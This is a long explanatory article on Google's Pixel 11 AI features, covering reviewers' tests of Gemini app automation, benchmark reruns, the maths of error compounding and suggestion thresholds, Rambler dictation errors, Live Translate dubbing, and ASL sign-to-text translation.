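Reporters have tested app automation on several phones since March. 9to5Google and Johnson, who wrote *Gemini task automation is slow, clunky, and super impressive*, were among the first. Gizmodo timed the feature most carefully on the new phones, in *Google Pixel 11 Pro and 11 Pro XL Review*. Siddiqui and Singh tested it after it expanded to India.

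| Tester | Phone | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson | Pixel 10 Pro and Galaxy S26 Ultra | Dinner order | Took nine minutes |
| 9to5Google | Galaxy S26 Ultra | Chicken sandwich on Uber Eats | Reached checkout |
| Gizmodo | Pixel 11 Pro series | Five groceries from Walmart, three tests | Items chosen each time; 2 min 39 s when timed |
| Gizmodo | Pixel 11 Pro series | Uber to the Empire State Building | Reached the payment screen |
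| Siddiqui | Galaxy S26 Ultra | Restaurant meal on Zomato | Reached payment |
| Singh | Pixel 10 | Uber fares to the airport; groceries on Blinkit; repeat coffee order on Zomato | All three satisfactory, after some back-and-forth on the orders |

Gemini usually completed the task. In one case, Zomato opened on an unexpected screen about dark mode, and Gemini exited it before searching for the restaurant. The worst failure came in 9to5Google's testing, when the live view of a task filled the phone's screen and would not close until the tester forced a restart. In the food and grocery orders by 9to5Google, Gizmodo, Siddiqui and Singh, Gemini left payment to the user.

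These reports cover about ten tasks, which is too few to establish a failure rate. An assistant that failed a quarter of its tasks would still have about a 6% chance of completing ten in a row (0.75^10). The testers also chose ordinary errands in popular apps, which are the cases Google has worked on longest.

Speed was a more consistent problem. Gizmodo's reviewer added the same five groceries by hand in just under half the time Gemini took, and also found it quicker to order the Uber manually. 9to5Google's reviewer mostly wanted automation for calling a car, but was usually in a rush when doing so and went back to typing and tapping (*Pixel 11 Pro Initial Review*, 2026).

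Gizmodo's three grocery tests also show how hard it is to define success. Gizmodo asked for milk, pasta, beans, red chili flakes and Cheerios, and Gemini picked different brands at different prices each time. It always found Cheerios, the only item requested by brand, but the box size and price varied. A benchmark that only checks for the five items would pass all three carts, while a shopper on a budget might reject two of them.

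### Benchmark scores and real phones

AndroidWorld provides a larger sample. It runs on an emulator, software that imitates a phone, and a program checks whether each task ended in the right state. People complete about 80% of the tasks. Five AI systems on the public leaderboard had scores of 100% on 9 November 2026, according to *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026).

Agents have sometimes scored below their published results when other researchers ran them. *AndroidFlux* (2026) reports a published score of 97.4% for an agent called FinalRun, but the agent completed 83 of 116 tasks, or 71.55%, in a rerun. Differences in settings or the underlying model could explain some of the drop. The highest-scoring agent in the reruns, MobileRun, used Google's Gemini Flash 3.0 and completed 95 tasks, or 81.9%.

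Tasks are harder still on real phones. The agent in *HyMobileAgent* scored 82.6% on AndroidWorld but only 42.0% on a second test, which used Chinese apps on physical phones. Commercial apps have advertisements, pop-ups and layouts that change from week to week, and an emulator with a fixed set of apps leaves out much of this.

*HyMobileAgent* also reports a score of 80.2% on AndroidWorld for Gemini 3.1, a large cloud model. That is about the human level, but it isn't a success rate for app automation on the Pixel 11, which uses Google's own software around the model and works in a restricted set of apps. Google's launch posts and help page give no success rate for the feature.

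### How small errors add up

Long tasks are difficult even for an agent that rarely makes a mistake. If each step succeeds with the same probability, independently of the others, and nobody corrects anything, then:

**chance of a faultless task = (reliability per step)^(number of steps)**

An agent that gets 98% of steps right fails about one in three 20-step tasks, because its chance of completing all 20 steps without an error is 0.98^20 ≈ 67%.

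| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 80 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 2% |
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 20% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 45% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 92% |

Twenty steps is a realistic length for a phone task. *Learning with Challenges* (2026) describes a dataset of 8,334 recorded phone tasks that involve more than one app and average 15.3 steps. If each grocery item takes four actions (tapping the search box, typing, choosing and adding), Gizmodo's five items take 20 steps and a list of 20 items takes 80. Brooks's "long grocery list" is therefore a much harder test than a single sandwich.

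Agents can notice and repair some of their errors. Because Gemini looks at the screen again after each action, it may see that it has opened the wrong product and go back. *AndroidFlux* tested this kind of recovery by starting agents after a first error had already happened. MobileRun still completed 54 of 80 tasks (67.5%), while Mobile-Agent-v3-7B, the weakest of the multi-part agents, completed 31 (39%).

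In the example, an agent as good as MobileRun at recovering from errors would rescue about two thirds of the 33% of tasks with at least one error, raising the overall success rate from 67% to about 89%. With the weaker agent's recovery rate, it would rise to only 80%. These estimates are rough because the recovery rates come from tasks other than grocery orders, but they show that noticing mistakes can matter as much as avoiding them. For this reason, some developers have one part of the system plan, another act and a third check the result.

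Restarting a failed task from the beginning only sometimes helps. Midscene, which makes automation software, reports that its agent completed 93.1% of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks on the first attempt, 95.7% within two and 97.4% within three. Eight tasks failed at first, and three still failed after three attempts. If failures were pure chance, a second attempt would have left fewer than one on average, but some tasks are too hard for the agent and it fails them repeatedly.

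A benchmark also resets the phone before each attempt. In real use, items from a failed attempt may still be in the shopping cart when Gemini starts again, so the user could end up buying the same item twice.

Users catch many of the remaining errors when they check the cart at the end, before the errors cost money. If 11% of carts contained an error and the user spotted nine out of ten of them, about 1% of orders would go through with an error. The user would still have to correct the other carts by hand, and would miss more errors on a long list.

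Checking Gemini's work also takes time. In Gizmodo's test, Gemini took 159 seconds to fill a grocery cart that the reviewer filled by hand in less than 80. A user who did something else while Gemini worked, then spent 20 seconds checking the cart, would save about a minute. But Google calls monitoring the most important protection against Gemini's mistakes, and watching the whole task would take about twice as long as filling the cart by hand.

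## How the phone offers information without being asked

The Pixel 11's Proactive Assistance feature suggests information when the phone detects that the user may need it, such as a flight time that a friend has just asked about. App automation, by contrast, starts when the user gives Gemini a command. Ignoring a bad suggestion is easier than undoing a wrong order, but the phone has to determine many times a day whether a suggestion is worth the interruption.

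### From a friend's question to a flight card

Google's launch post describes the flight card that appears when a friend asks about a trip, but not the steps that lead to it. The settings that reviewers found, together with Google's documentation for the earlier Magic Cue, suggest roughly this sequence:

1. The user turns the feature on and chooses which apps it can draw on. In April, Android Authority's *Here's your first look at Google's upcoming 'Proactive Assistance' feature for Gemini* (2026) found Contacts, Messages, Gmail and Calendar among the choices in unreleased code.
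2. The phone processes data from these apps in advance. Magic Cue needs 24 hours after setup and processes new data while the phone charges, according to Google's *Get personal suggestions on your Pixel with Magic Cue*.
3. The friend's message arrives. The feature can use the screen, notifications and the phone's location, as Keverenge (2026), in *One of the Pixel 11’s exclusive features is already showing up*, reports.
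4. A model works out that the question is about a flight and looks for a match, such as a confirmation email or a calendar entry.
5. If there is no good match, the phone shows nothing. PhoneArena's *Google is betting big with Pixel 10's Magic Cue* describes the older feature this way.
6. If there is a match, the card appears in the chat. It includes the flight's live status and a tracking link that the user can share, according to Sood.
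7. When the user taps the card, a panel with the flight details slides up from the bottom of the screen. The user can then select what to share, as 9to5Google found.

This description of the fourth step is mostly inference, because these sources don't explain how the model scores a match. The phone must also get some of its information from the internet, since an old booking email can't show that today's flight is late.

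Processing data in advance can delay suggestions. If Proactive Assistance works like Magic Cue, a restaurant table booked at noon may not appear in them until after the phone has charged.

Magic Cue can also draw on recent screen activity and on the email address and phone number linked to the user's Google Account. It uses only one account per phone and does not work in a work profile. Users can press and hold a suggestion to see where it came from.

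Android's separate contextual suggestions feature learns from the user's habits. In Google's example, a music app suggests a playlist that the user often plays at a certain time and place. Proactive Assistance can respond to a question that nobody has asked before if the answer is in the user's data.

### What the Pixel 11 can suggest

The table combines examples from Google's launch post with others that reviewers described.

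| Situation | What the phone shows | What the user can do with a tap |
|---|---|---|
| A friend asks about a trip | Booking details and flight status | See more details and choose what to share |
| A friend suggests a restaurant | The restaurant's Google Maps listing | Read the listing without leaving the chat |
| A friend asks whether the user is free on Friday | A calendar prompt | Check that day before adding an event |
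| The user is texting about dinner | A suggested prompt to reserve a table | Pass the request to Gemini |
| An airline or hotel app shows a membership number | A suggestion to save it | Add the number to Google Wallet |
| The user looks up a place, then opens a ride-hailing app | The place as a suggested destination | Enter it without copying the address |
| The user is waiting at a restaurant | The restaurant's name on the lock screen | See popular dishes and seats in Google Maps |
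| The user arrives at a shop | A loyalty card already saved in Wallet | Open the card at the checkout |

Tapping the suggested prompt for a reservation starts a task that Gemini carries out. The other suggestions, including the cards, display information, save it or move it between apps.

The restaurant and shop suggestions appear in At a Glance, the area at the top of the Pixel's home and lock screens that also shows the weather and appointments. Google Maps draws its restaurant insights from hundreds of reviews and photos, according to Zack. Both functions are still in preview. Android Authority's *Pixel 11's At a Glance wants to tell you what's good* (2026) reported that Google is focusing on "low-density areas" first. This is probably because a phone can't easily tell which of several neighbouring restaurants its owner is in.

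Google limits these features to adults in selected countries. It also notes that heavier use may require a subscription, as Engadget pointed out.

### Deciding whether to interrupt

Any system that makes unprompted suggestions has to balance the time saved by useful suggestions against the distraction of useless ones. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, set out this reasoning in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), a paper on interfaces in which either the person or the software can act first. His example was LookOut, a program that read a user's email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and compared the expected value of helping with that of doing nothing.

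In a simplified version, a useful card saves the user *b* seconds, a useless one costs *c* seconds, and *p* is the probability that the card is useful. Showing the card saves *pb* seconds on average and costs *(1 − p)c*. It is worth showing if the saving is larger than the cost, which is the case when:

**p > c / (b + c)**

For example, if a flight card saves 20 seconds of searching through email and a useless card takes up 5 seconds of attention, the threshold is 5 ÷ (20 + 5), or 20%. Cards would then save time overall even if almost four out of five were useless.

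Few people would put up with that many useless cards for long. Users who often see bad suggestions also learn to ignore the good ones, so each useless card may in effect lose them well over 5 seconds. If the loss were 20 seconds, the threshold would rise to 50%.

Showing mostly useful cards is also hard because most messages don't call for one. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 messages do, and the phone recognises 18 of them. If it also reacts to 5% of the other 980, it will show 49 useless cards, and only 27% of its cards will be useful. Cutting these false alarms to 1% would raise the share to about 65%. The phone could do this by showing a card only when a message contains an exact date or time, but it would then miss many vaguer questions.

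The formula also leaves out misleading cards. If a card shows the wrong departure time and the user loses an hour, that error cancels the time saved by about 180 correct cards at 20 seconds each. For flights and payments, accuracy therefore matters more than avoiding irrelevant cards.

Besides acting or doing nothing, LookOut could ask the user first. Asking makes sense at a lower probability that the user wants the action, because a needless question does less harm than a needless action. The Pixel 11 handles restaurant reservations similarly, offering a prompt unasked but letting the user decide whether to start the task.

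Google's launch post and Magic Cue help page don't give the probability threshold for showing a card or the share of cards that users find helpful. Even if Google doesn't use this formula, its choice of when to show a card implies some threshold.

### From Magic Cue to Proactive Assistance

Google introduced Magic Cue with the Pixel 10 in August 2025. In *4 ways Pixel's Magic Cue can help you save time*, Darling (2025) described it showing flight details from Gmail when the user phones an airline, and finding a photo that a friend has asked for. Magic Cue could also answer a friend's question about a dinner reservation with the time or address. It ran on the phone's Tensor G5 chip and Gemini Nano, although Google now says on its help page that it runs on the device "or in the cloud".

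Early reviews were partly favourable. Gizmodo wrote that the Pixel 10 phones delivered on the "longtime dream" of a proactive assistant. Engadget's *Google Pixel 10 Pro and Pro XL review* compared Magic Cue at its best to wizardry but found as many limitations as successes. Magic Cue could miss a work event planned in Slack if nobody had added it to the calendar, and it ignored appointments more than ten days away. It also didn't work in Google Chat, Discord or Line, the kinds of app the reviewer largely used instead of texting.

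Signs of a new name for Magic Cue appeared before the Pixel 11 launch. In July, Android Authority's *Magic Cue on the Pixel 10 could be about to pick up* (2026) reported that Google's Phone app used the name "Proactive Assistance" in text linked to Magic Cue's internal code name, "beacon". Five days before the launch, Android Authority's *Google puts the finishing touches on Proactive Assistance* (2026) still found the old name in the code for another Pixel 11 feature, which records voice notes.

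In July, 9to5Google expected the rebranded feature to work as before. After using it on the Pixel 11 Pro, the site's reviewer singled out the panel that opens after a tap as a real improvement over Magic Cue. For example, the panel shows the relevant part of the calendar so the user can check that the evening is free before adding an event.

Google initially reserved Proactive Assistance for the Pixel 11. In September, a YouTube channel found the feature's settings on a Pixel 10 Pro XL running a test version of Android, but had not yet received any suggestions.

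### What reviewers found on the Pixel 11

Most reviewers got little from the new version. Android Authority's *Using the Pixel 11 Pro for a week confirmed my biggest fear* (2026) reported random snippets of text above the keyboard in Chrome and Maps, none of them helpful. Android Authority's *The Pixel 11 Pro should be a disappointment* (2026) reported no useful suggestions after about three weeks. One card offered a summary of a restaurant that the reviewer and their partner had already chosen.

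Android Authority said suggestions were scarce because many actions worked only in Google Messages or the Phone app, and conversations without specific dates and times didn't trigger them. The phone may avoid false alarms by missing vaguer requests, although limited app support would also make suggestions scarce.

TechRadar's *I spent a week with the Google Pixel 11 Pro* shows how much the results depend on the tester's circumstances. After more than a week, the reviewer couldn't tell whether anything had come from Proactive Assistance, but nobody had asked them about a flight in that time. Their family also uses Apple's iMessage, which the reviewer accesses on Android through BlueBubbles, a third-party program. If Proactive Assistance doesn't work with BlueBubbles, it would have missed the family's conversations. The reviewer also got no meal recommendations at restaurants, which may be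 because the preview was limited.

Android Central's *I spent a week testing the Google Pixel 11 Pro* likewise found that the feature did nothing notable, much like Magic Cue. But Engadget's *Pixel 11 Pro review* (2026) said the suggestions might prove helpful with longer use, though the reviewer had not had time to test every new function.

The 9to5Google and Gizmodo reviews were more positive. 9to5Google's reviewer liked getting a place from Maps as a one-tap suggestion in a ride-hailing app and called the membership cards in At a Glance promising. Gizmodo's reviewer welcomed more frequent suggestions in more apps but did not trust Gemini with important information such as flight details.

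These doubts make even a correct card less useful. If the user spends 10 of the 20 seconds saved in the earlier example checking the original email, the benefit falls to 10 seconds and the threshold rises from 20% to 33%. Google tells Magic Cue users to double-check suggestions before sharing information. The new panel may help, because the user can check a calendar entry without opening another app.

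These reviews describe a handful of people's experiences over one to three weeks, and none measured how often the feature succeeds. A tester can count bad cards but may not notice when a good card fails to appear. A better test would load a phone with known bookings and appointments, send it a fixed set of messages, and record what share of the cards were correct and useful and what share of suitable messages produced a card. The reviews suggest that few suitable messages produce a card, at least outside Google's own messaging app, but they provide much less evidence about how many cards are correct and useful.

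### Filling in forms and building widgets

Two other Gemini Intelligence features can use personal data or preferences, but the user has to ask for them. The first, Intelligent Autofill, relies on Personal Intelligence, an opt-in function that lets Gemini use information from connected Google apps such as Gmail and Photos.

Ordinary autofill enters details that the user has saved, such as a name and address. With Personal Intelligence, Android will also fill in forms in Chrome and other apps with relevant details from the connected apps, according to Brooks. On a hotel's check-in form, for instance, it might enter the booking number from a confirmation email. The user has to connect Gemini to autofill first and can disconnect it in the settings.

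The user has already opened the form, so the phone doesn't have to predict whether they need help. It still has to find the right details, and the user could easily overlook a plausible but outdated membership number in a long form. The Pixel 11 reviews discussed above do not cover the feature, so they give no evidence of its accuracy.

The second feature, Create My Widget, builds a home-screen widget from the user's description. The user can then resize it, and Brooks promised that the feature would also come to Wear OS watches.

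One of Brooks's examples is a weather widget for a cyclist, which selects only wind speed and rain from a forecast. Another suggests three new high-protein recipes every week. The recipes are harder to check than the forecast, because a cook would have to add up the protein in the ingredients, while a cyclist could look at any weather app.

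## Dictation that rewrites speech, and live translation of audio

Rambler had a much warmer reception than Proactive Assistance. Droid Life (2026) quoted Pixel 11 owners who called the dictation feature their favourite, including one who now dictates by default because of it. However, Rambler's mistakes can matter more, because it may change the meaning of a message that goes out under the user's name.

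### How Rambler turns speech into a message

Ordinary dictation writes down the words as the user speaks. Gboard still offers it as the "Standard" mode. Rambler produces nothing until the user has finished, as Li (2026), in *Pixel 11’s Gboard Rambler is prompt-based, rather than real-time*, explains:

1. The user taps the microphone icon on the keyboard.
2. The user speaks. A moving waveform shows that Rambler is listening, but no text appears.
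3. The user taps a checkmark to end the session.
4. The edited text appears.
5. To change or extend the text, the user taps the microphone again and asks for a different style, more detail or emoji.

The wait is hard to avoid because a speaker may correct the start of a sentence at its end. Rambler needs the whole thought before it can write the final version, according to 9to5Google's *Pixel 11’s ‘Rambler’ voice-to-text is a game-changer*.

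Rambler runs on Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, a speech-to-text model that Google opened to outside developers later in August. Google's documentation describes two modes. The "verbatim" mode transcribes everything, including each "um" and false start. The "smart" mode removes these, applies spoken corrections, and formats lists, dates and sums of money. Rambler's behaviour matches the smart mode.

In May, Brooks promised that Rambler would pick out the important parts of what the user says and fit them into a concise message. This is more ambitious than deleting an "um", which rarely does any harm, because condensing requires a judgement about what is important.

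### What condensing can change

The sentence below is an invented illustration, and the three versions show what different systems could produce from it.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Word for word | Um, I can probably come on Friday, no, Saturday, with, like, ten people, but don't book the table yet. |
| Careful clean-up | I can probably come on Saturday with about ten people, but don't book the table yet. |
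| Condensed too far | I can come on Saturday with ten people. |

The careful version changes "like" to "about" because the word marks an estimate here. Brooks counts "likes" among the fillers people use when they talk, but a system that always deleted them would turn the estimate into an exact number. The shortest version is the easiest to read, but it loses "probably" and the request to wait, so the friend who receives it might reasonably book a table.

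Corrections can be ambiguous too. In one of Google's examples, a speaker wants to "invite Alice and, wait no, Bob and Carol". The smart mode writes that they should invite Bob and Carol. This is a natural reading, but the speaker may have been correcting only the name about to follow "Alice and", and so meant to invite all three. A reader could notice this ambiguity in a word-for-word transcript, but the smart version removes any sign of it.

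### Switching languages in one message

Many people mix languages when they speak, and Brooks gives English and Hindi as an example that Rambler can handle. Someone might say "Kal I'll be late", where the Hindi word "kal" can mean either "tomorrow" or "yesterday". An English-only recogniser could transcribe this as "Call I'll be late". One that handles both languages can recognise "kal", and the English "I'll" shows that it means "tomorrow".

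Gemini 3.5 Transcribe detects the language automatically and can follow a switch in the middle of a sentence. Google still advises developers to specify the language when they know it, since this improves accuracy.

The model supports more than 85 languages, including Hindi, Japanese, Arabic, Swahili and Cantonese. Google's *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* says Rambler is available only in "select countries and languages", so Pixel owners may not be able to use it in all of them. Tate (2026) reported in *Google's impressive Rambler dictation tech is now available on Pixel 10 devices* that the feature reached the Pixel 10 series on 10 November.

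### Where the processing happens, and what Google keeps

Rambler polishes dictated text on Google's servers, according to a Google support page cited in Android Authority's *Gboard Rambler has a usage limit* (2026). However, Android Authority has also listed Rambler among the phone's on-device features. Rambler switches to a simpler offline mode when there is no good connection or when the user reaches a usage limit. Google has not explained how large that limit is.

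The offline mode adds punctuation and capital letters and does basic clean-up, but it can't rewrite the style or follow complex spoken edits. Android Authority presumes that it also leaves in filler words. Offline dictation is therefore close to what older Pixels offer.

The rival keyboard SwiftKey has a similar dictation mode that works entirely offline and on any Android phone, as Android Authority's *SwiftKey’s answer to Gboard’s Rambler mode has one big privacy advantage* (2026) reported in September.

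Brooks says that Rambler uses audio only to transcribe in real time and does not store it. The audio still has to leave the phone for the full version of the feature, and in that statement Brooks doesn't mention the resulting text. Gboard as a whole makes an exception for users who choose to donate snippets of their dictation, which Google stores to improve speech recognition, according to Google's *Learn how Gboard gets better*.

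Gboard may also store words it learns from dictation. Android Authority's *Gboard's Rambler could learn your slang as you speak along* (2026) describes a "Rambler Dictionary" for these words in a test version of the keyboard. This could help with names and slang, which speech recognition often gets wrong.

### Writing tools that imitate the user

Gboard can also edit text the user has typed. Google's *Use writing tools with Gboard* lists fixed options, such as proofreading, shortening, and making a message more professional or more friendly. With the Pixel 11, Zack announced enhanced tools that help write messages in the user's "own personal style".

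A preset such as "friendly" gives everyone much the same tone. To imitate one person, a model needs evidence of how that person writes, such as earlier messages. Zack doesn't explain where the tools get this evidence or how closely the results match the person's style. A good imitation would make a wrong detail harder for the recipient to spot, because the message would sound like the sender.

### What testers found

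Testers were mostly impressed with Rambler's transcription. 9to5Google's reviewer said it had a higher success rate than anything else they had tried, though it occasionally botched a message. Pathak (2026), in *How to add the Pixel 11's Rambler feature to your Android phone*, tried an unofficial version on a Pixel 9a. It handled Pathak's Indian accent well, as well as a deadline that changed from 3 p.m. to 4 p.m. mid-sentence, but it struggled with brand names, including "Rambler".

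Longer texts caused more trouble. A journalist who dictated a whole article for Tom's Guide, *I wrote and edited this article with Pixel 11's 'Rambler' dictation feature*, found the spoken editing inconsistent. One attempted edit erased several paragraphs, which the journalist didn't notice for some time but could restore in Google Docs. The journalist still called Rambler a huge improvement on other free phone dictation, but considered it better suited to short texts.

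In a personal blog post, *Gboard's Rambler Rewrites Your Intent*, Brunelle describes dictating notes about things to add to an article later. Rambler treated some of the notes as requests and made up the missing information.

| What the tester said | What Rambler wrote | Tester |
|---|---|---|
| "other" | "are there" | Tom's Guide |
| "asking of it" | "asking for it" | Tom's Guide |
| "Provide citations" | "(Smith, 2023)", a made-up reference | Brunelle |
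| A note to work out how long Brunelle had used GrapheneOS, a version of Android | "about two years" (the real figure was 14 months) | Brunelle |

The first two are ordinary recognition errors, and a reader can often guess the intended words. The last two happen because the user dictates text and gives instructions through the same microphone, without marking which is which. Pathak liked being able to mix the two. But "provide citations" can be text to write down or a command, and a fluent wrong answer gives the reader no hint of the error.

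Several testers wanted a live preview. 9to5Google pointed to one that the phone maker Nothing has shown, in which a rough transcript appears as the user talks and the polished version then replaces it. This would reveal misheard words early, but the user would need to see the two versions side by side to catch changes the model makes during the final edit.

9to5Google's reviewer values Rambler most when driving, because there is less need to wait for a red light and check the message. But drivers who skip that check are also the most likely to send a detail that Rambler invented. A user writing on the blog Aestumanda also found that Rambler no longer accepts the spoken command "send", so they have to tap the screen.

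### Why error rates miss changes of meaning

Google's published accuracy figures for Gemini 3.5 Transcribe are word error rates. They compare a transcript with a correct reference text:

**word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words in the reference**

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured an error rate of 2.6%, or about one error in a 40-word message, when the model processed complete recordings. The streaming version, which transcribes while the person is still talking, had an error rate of 4.0%. On FLEURS, a test that covers many languages, Google reports error rates of 5.04% for complete recordings and 5.50% for streaming.

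These rates are a poor measure of clean-up. The careful version of the invented 19-word sentence about the table leaves out "um", "Friday" and "no" and replaces "like". Against a word-for-word reference, those four changes count as errors, so its error rate is 21% even though it keeps the meaning. A transcript that only changed "Saturday" to "Sunday" would have an error rate of 5%, but the friend would expect ten people on the wrong day.

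In its announcement, Google didn't report how often the edited messages change the speaker's meaning. Brunelle's examples show that this happens, but not how often, because Brunelle picked the most striking ones. To measure the frequency, people would have to compare many recordings with the edited messages and count lost conditions, changed facts and invented content separately.

### Live Translate for videos, podcasts and voice messages

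Live Translate is a group of translation features on Google's Pixel phones. The Pixel 11 adds dubbing, in which the phone plays a translated voice over a video or podcast. The user starts the video, taps a button that appears at the top of the screen and chooses a language. The phone does the translation itself, according to Google's *Translate speech & text on your Pixel phone or Pixel Tablet*.

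| Feature | Pixel phones | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Dubbing of videos and podcasts | Pixel 11 series | "Select" languages |
| Translated phone calls | Pixel 10 and later | Certain languages |
| Translated text messages | Pixel 6 and later | 24 |
| Offline conversations in the Google Translate app | Pixel 9, 10 and 11 series | English and ten others |

Google's *Translate the world in real time* gives the figure of 24 languages for text, and TechRadar's *Google’s Live Translate tool now works offline* describes the offline mode.

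Neither Zack's launch post nor the help page lists the dubbing languages. Italian doesn't seem to be one of them, since Google's store page suggests translated captions for an Italian cooking video, and Google offers those captions for languages without dubbing. Voice messages also get captions, according to the help page, so the user reads the translation instead of hearing it.

Dubbing works in YouTube and some other video and podcast apps, but it does not translate music. Google says it works best with one clear speaker and little background noise. It should therefore handle a lecture much better than a panel discussion or a film with a loud soundtrack.

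### A chain of models or a single one

Google has used two designs for translating speech. The older one is a chain:

1. A speech recognition model turns the audio into text.
2. A translation model turns that text into the other language.
3. A speech synthesis model reads the translation aloud.

Mistakes at each step can carry into the next and add up, much as they do over the steps of an app task. *Real-time speech-to-speech translation* (Misiunas and Ablavatski, 2025) reports that the chain also takes four to five seconds and usually produces speech in a generic voice.

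A team at Google built a single model that translates speech directly into speech, with a two-second delay. One part summarises the last ten seconds of audio, and another predicts the translated speech piece by piece, in a voice like the original speaker's. Good sound takes about 160 audio tokens a second. To generate them fast enough, the team stored each of the model's numbers in only 4 or 8 bits.

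The single model doesn't fully avoid the chain's errors, because the team made its training data by transcribing recordings, translating the text by machine and generating matching speech. Filters removed many bad examples, but the model learned any mistakes they missed.

The chain's main advantage is that it can support more languages, because developers can add one without building a new set of synchronised recordings. The single model performed well between English and five languages: Spanish, German, French, Italian and Portuguese. Translated calls on the Pixel 10 therefore use both designs. Sood reports that the Pixel 11's dubbing builds on the same technology as calls, so it may also use both.

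### Trading delay for accuracy

A translator who waits longer hears more of the sentence. This matters in German, where the verb often comes last. In "Ich habe den Vertrag mit der neuen Firma in Berlin gestern nicht unterschrieben" ("I did not sign the contract with the new company in Berlin yesterday"), the words for "not" and "signed" are the last two of 13.

At 150 words a minute, a two-second delay covers the first five words, up to "the contract with". At that point the speaker hasn't said what happened to the contract, so the system has to guess or wait. A five-second delay would cover almost the whole sentence.

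Misiunas and Ablavatski confirmed the general pattern by varying the delay in translations between Spanish and English. They measured quality with BLEU, a score based on how many words and phrases a translation shares with a reference translation. A longer delay improved the translation but made conversation harder. They settled on two seconds, not counting the model's computing time, as suitable for most languages. They plan to let the delay vary, which would help with languages whose word order differs greatly from English.

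The delay could be longer when dubbing a video than when translating a phone call, because nobody is waiting to reply. But the voice would then lag further behind the picture, and viewers might hear a joke after the audience in the video had stopped laughing.

*Google Real Time Translation Review 2025*, by the translation and localisation agency Locaria, tested speech translation between English and Spanish in Google's video-call service, Meet. The agency found the feature promising for formal meetings but unreliable for casual speech. It translated idioms too literally, its delivery was choppy, and fast or overlapping speech caused problems. These results may not carry over to the Pixel 11, which has newer software and a different task. However, many podcasts consist of this kind of casual speech, with hosts who joke and interrupt each other.

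## Translating American Sign Language into text

The Pixel 11 also translates American Sign Language (ASL), which many deaf people in the United States and Canada use, into English text. The user signs to the phone's camera, and the text appears as if they had typed it. This feature runs on SL2T. Google DeepMind's *Putting sign language AI into users’ hands* (2026) describes the launch as the first time sign language AI has moved from the lab into consumer products.

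A deaf person could type instead, and for a short message that may be quicker. But ASL is the primary language of many Deaf people, as Keverenge (2026), in *Pixel 11's sign language translation feature looks seriously useful in real-world demo*, points out. For them, typing in English means writing in a second language. (The capital D refers to people who identify with a signing community and its culture.)

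### Why signing needs translation

ASL has its own vocabulary and grammar and is not a signed form of English, so software has to translate it, much as it would translate Japanese. The approach used in ordinary dictation, which writes down a speaker's words in the same language and order, doesn't work for ASL.

Signers also use their hands, arms, torso, head and face at the same time. The face and head can change the meaning of a sentence while the hands do exactly the same thing, as in this simplified example:

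| Signs made with the hands | Face and head | English meaning |
|---|---|---|
| YOU TIRED | Neutral | You're tired. |
| YOU TIRED | Raised eyebrows | Are you tired? |
| YOU TIRED | Headshake | You're not tired. |

Linguists call these signals non-manual markers. Early sign language gloves, which had sensors for the hands, could not detect them.

ASL also uses space for grammar. A signer can assign the space on the left to a friend and the space on the right to a teacher, then move the sign for "give" from left to right to show that the friend gave something to the teacher. Signers also use classifiers, which are handshapes that stand for a type of thing, such as a vehicle or a person. A signer can move the vehicle handshape to show in one gesture how a car went round a bend, which takes several words in English.

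Sign languages differ from one another. Google DeepMind counts more than 200, and other estimates exceed 300. British Sign Language is a separate language from ASL, even though English is the main spoken language in both Britain and the United States, so a feature that translates only ASL is of little use to most British signers.

### From the camera to English text

Google's descriptions of the feature give these steps:

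1. The user adds sign-to-text to the Gboard toolbar and signs to the front camera. One hand is enough if the other is holding the phone, according to Yuan (2026), in *Here's how to use sign-to-text translation on Pixel 11*.
2. MediaPipe Holistic, a small model on the phone, finds the position of points on the signer's body in the camera images.
3. The phone sends the coordinates of these points to Google's servers. It does not send the video, which it can discard immediately.
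4. SL2T translates the sequence of coordinates into English.
5. The text streams back to the phone while the user is still signing.
6. The user checks the draft, corrects it and sends it.

Only the tracking of body points runs on the phone, so sign-to-text needs an internet connection.

Reducing a person to a set of points removes most of the data in a video. Google DeepMind's post doesn't give the number of points SL2T uses, but an earlier Google model used 85 points in three dimensions, 15 times a second, which is 3,825 numbers a second (85 × 3 × 15). Uncompressed colour video at 1280 × 720 pixels and 30 frames a second has about 83 million.

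The coordinates leave out the user's surroundings, skin and clothes, but they can also leave out parts of the language. *FLEURS-ASL* (Tanzer, 2024), which describes the earlier model, calls body points a "fundamentally flawed approach in general" because they miss meaningful details such as the position of the tongue. It also warns that MediaPipe-style tracking cannot handle hands with an unusual number or shape of fingers. Because the server never receives the picture, SL2T cannot use it to correct tracking errors.

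Besides writing messages, users can sign to search the web or give Gemini a request. They can also sign their side of a face-to-face conversation in Live Transcribe, a Google app that shows speech as text. Gangwar (2026) reports in *The Pixel 11 Pro Fold can turn sign language into text* that the Pixel 11 Pro Fold also shows the translation on its outer screen, so that the other person can read it. This is convenient, but it probably makes the signer's corrections less effective, because the other person may read a mistake before the signer has fixed it.

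### Why SL2T skips glosses

Older translation systems work in two stages. A recognition model first labels each sign with a gloss, a written name such as TIRED, and a language model then turns the list of glosses into a sentence. The words in capital letters in the table above are glosses.

The main problem with glosses is that sentences with different meanings can share them. All three sentences in the table have the same two glosses, so a translator that receives only "YOU TIRED" can't tell a question from a denial. Researchers can add symbols for the face and for positions in space, but this makes annotation, which is already slow, even slower. Annotating glosses is also costly and requires expertise in the particular sign language, as *SignGPT* (2026) explains.

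A fixed list of glosses also limits the vocabulary. If a sign isn't on the list, the first stage can't label it correctly, and the second stage gets no signal that anything is missing.

SL2T converts coordinates directly to text, so its developers could train it on signing paired with ordinary translations or captions, which are far more plentiful than glossed video. However, its mistakes are harder to trace because it produces no intermediate gloss to inspect. In a gloss-based system, a developer can check whether a mistake came from misreading the sign or from mistranslating a correct gloss.

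### Training on more than 50 sign languages

Google DeepMind trained SL2T on over 100,000 hours of data in more than 50 sign languages, including about 25,000 hours in ASL. The team found that a model trained on many sign languages did better than models trained on one, which suggests that some of what a model learns from one language carries over to others.

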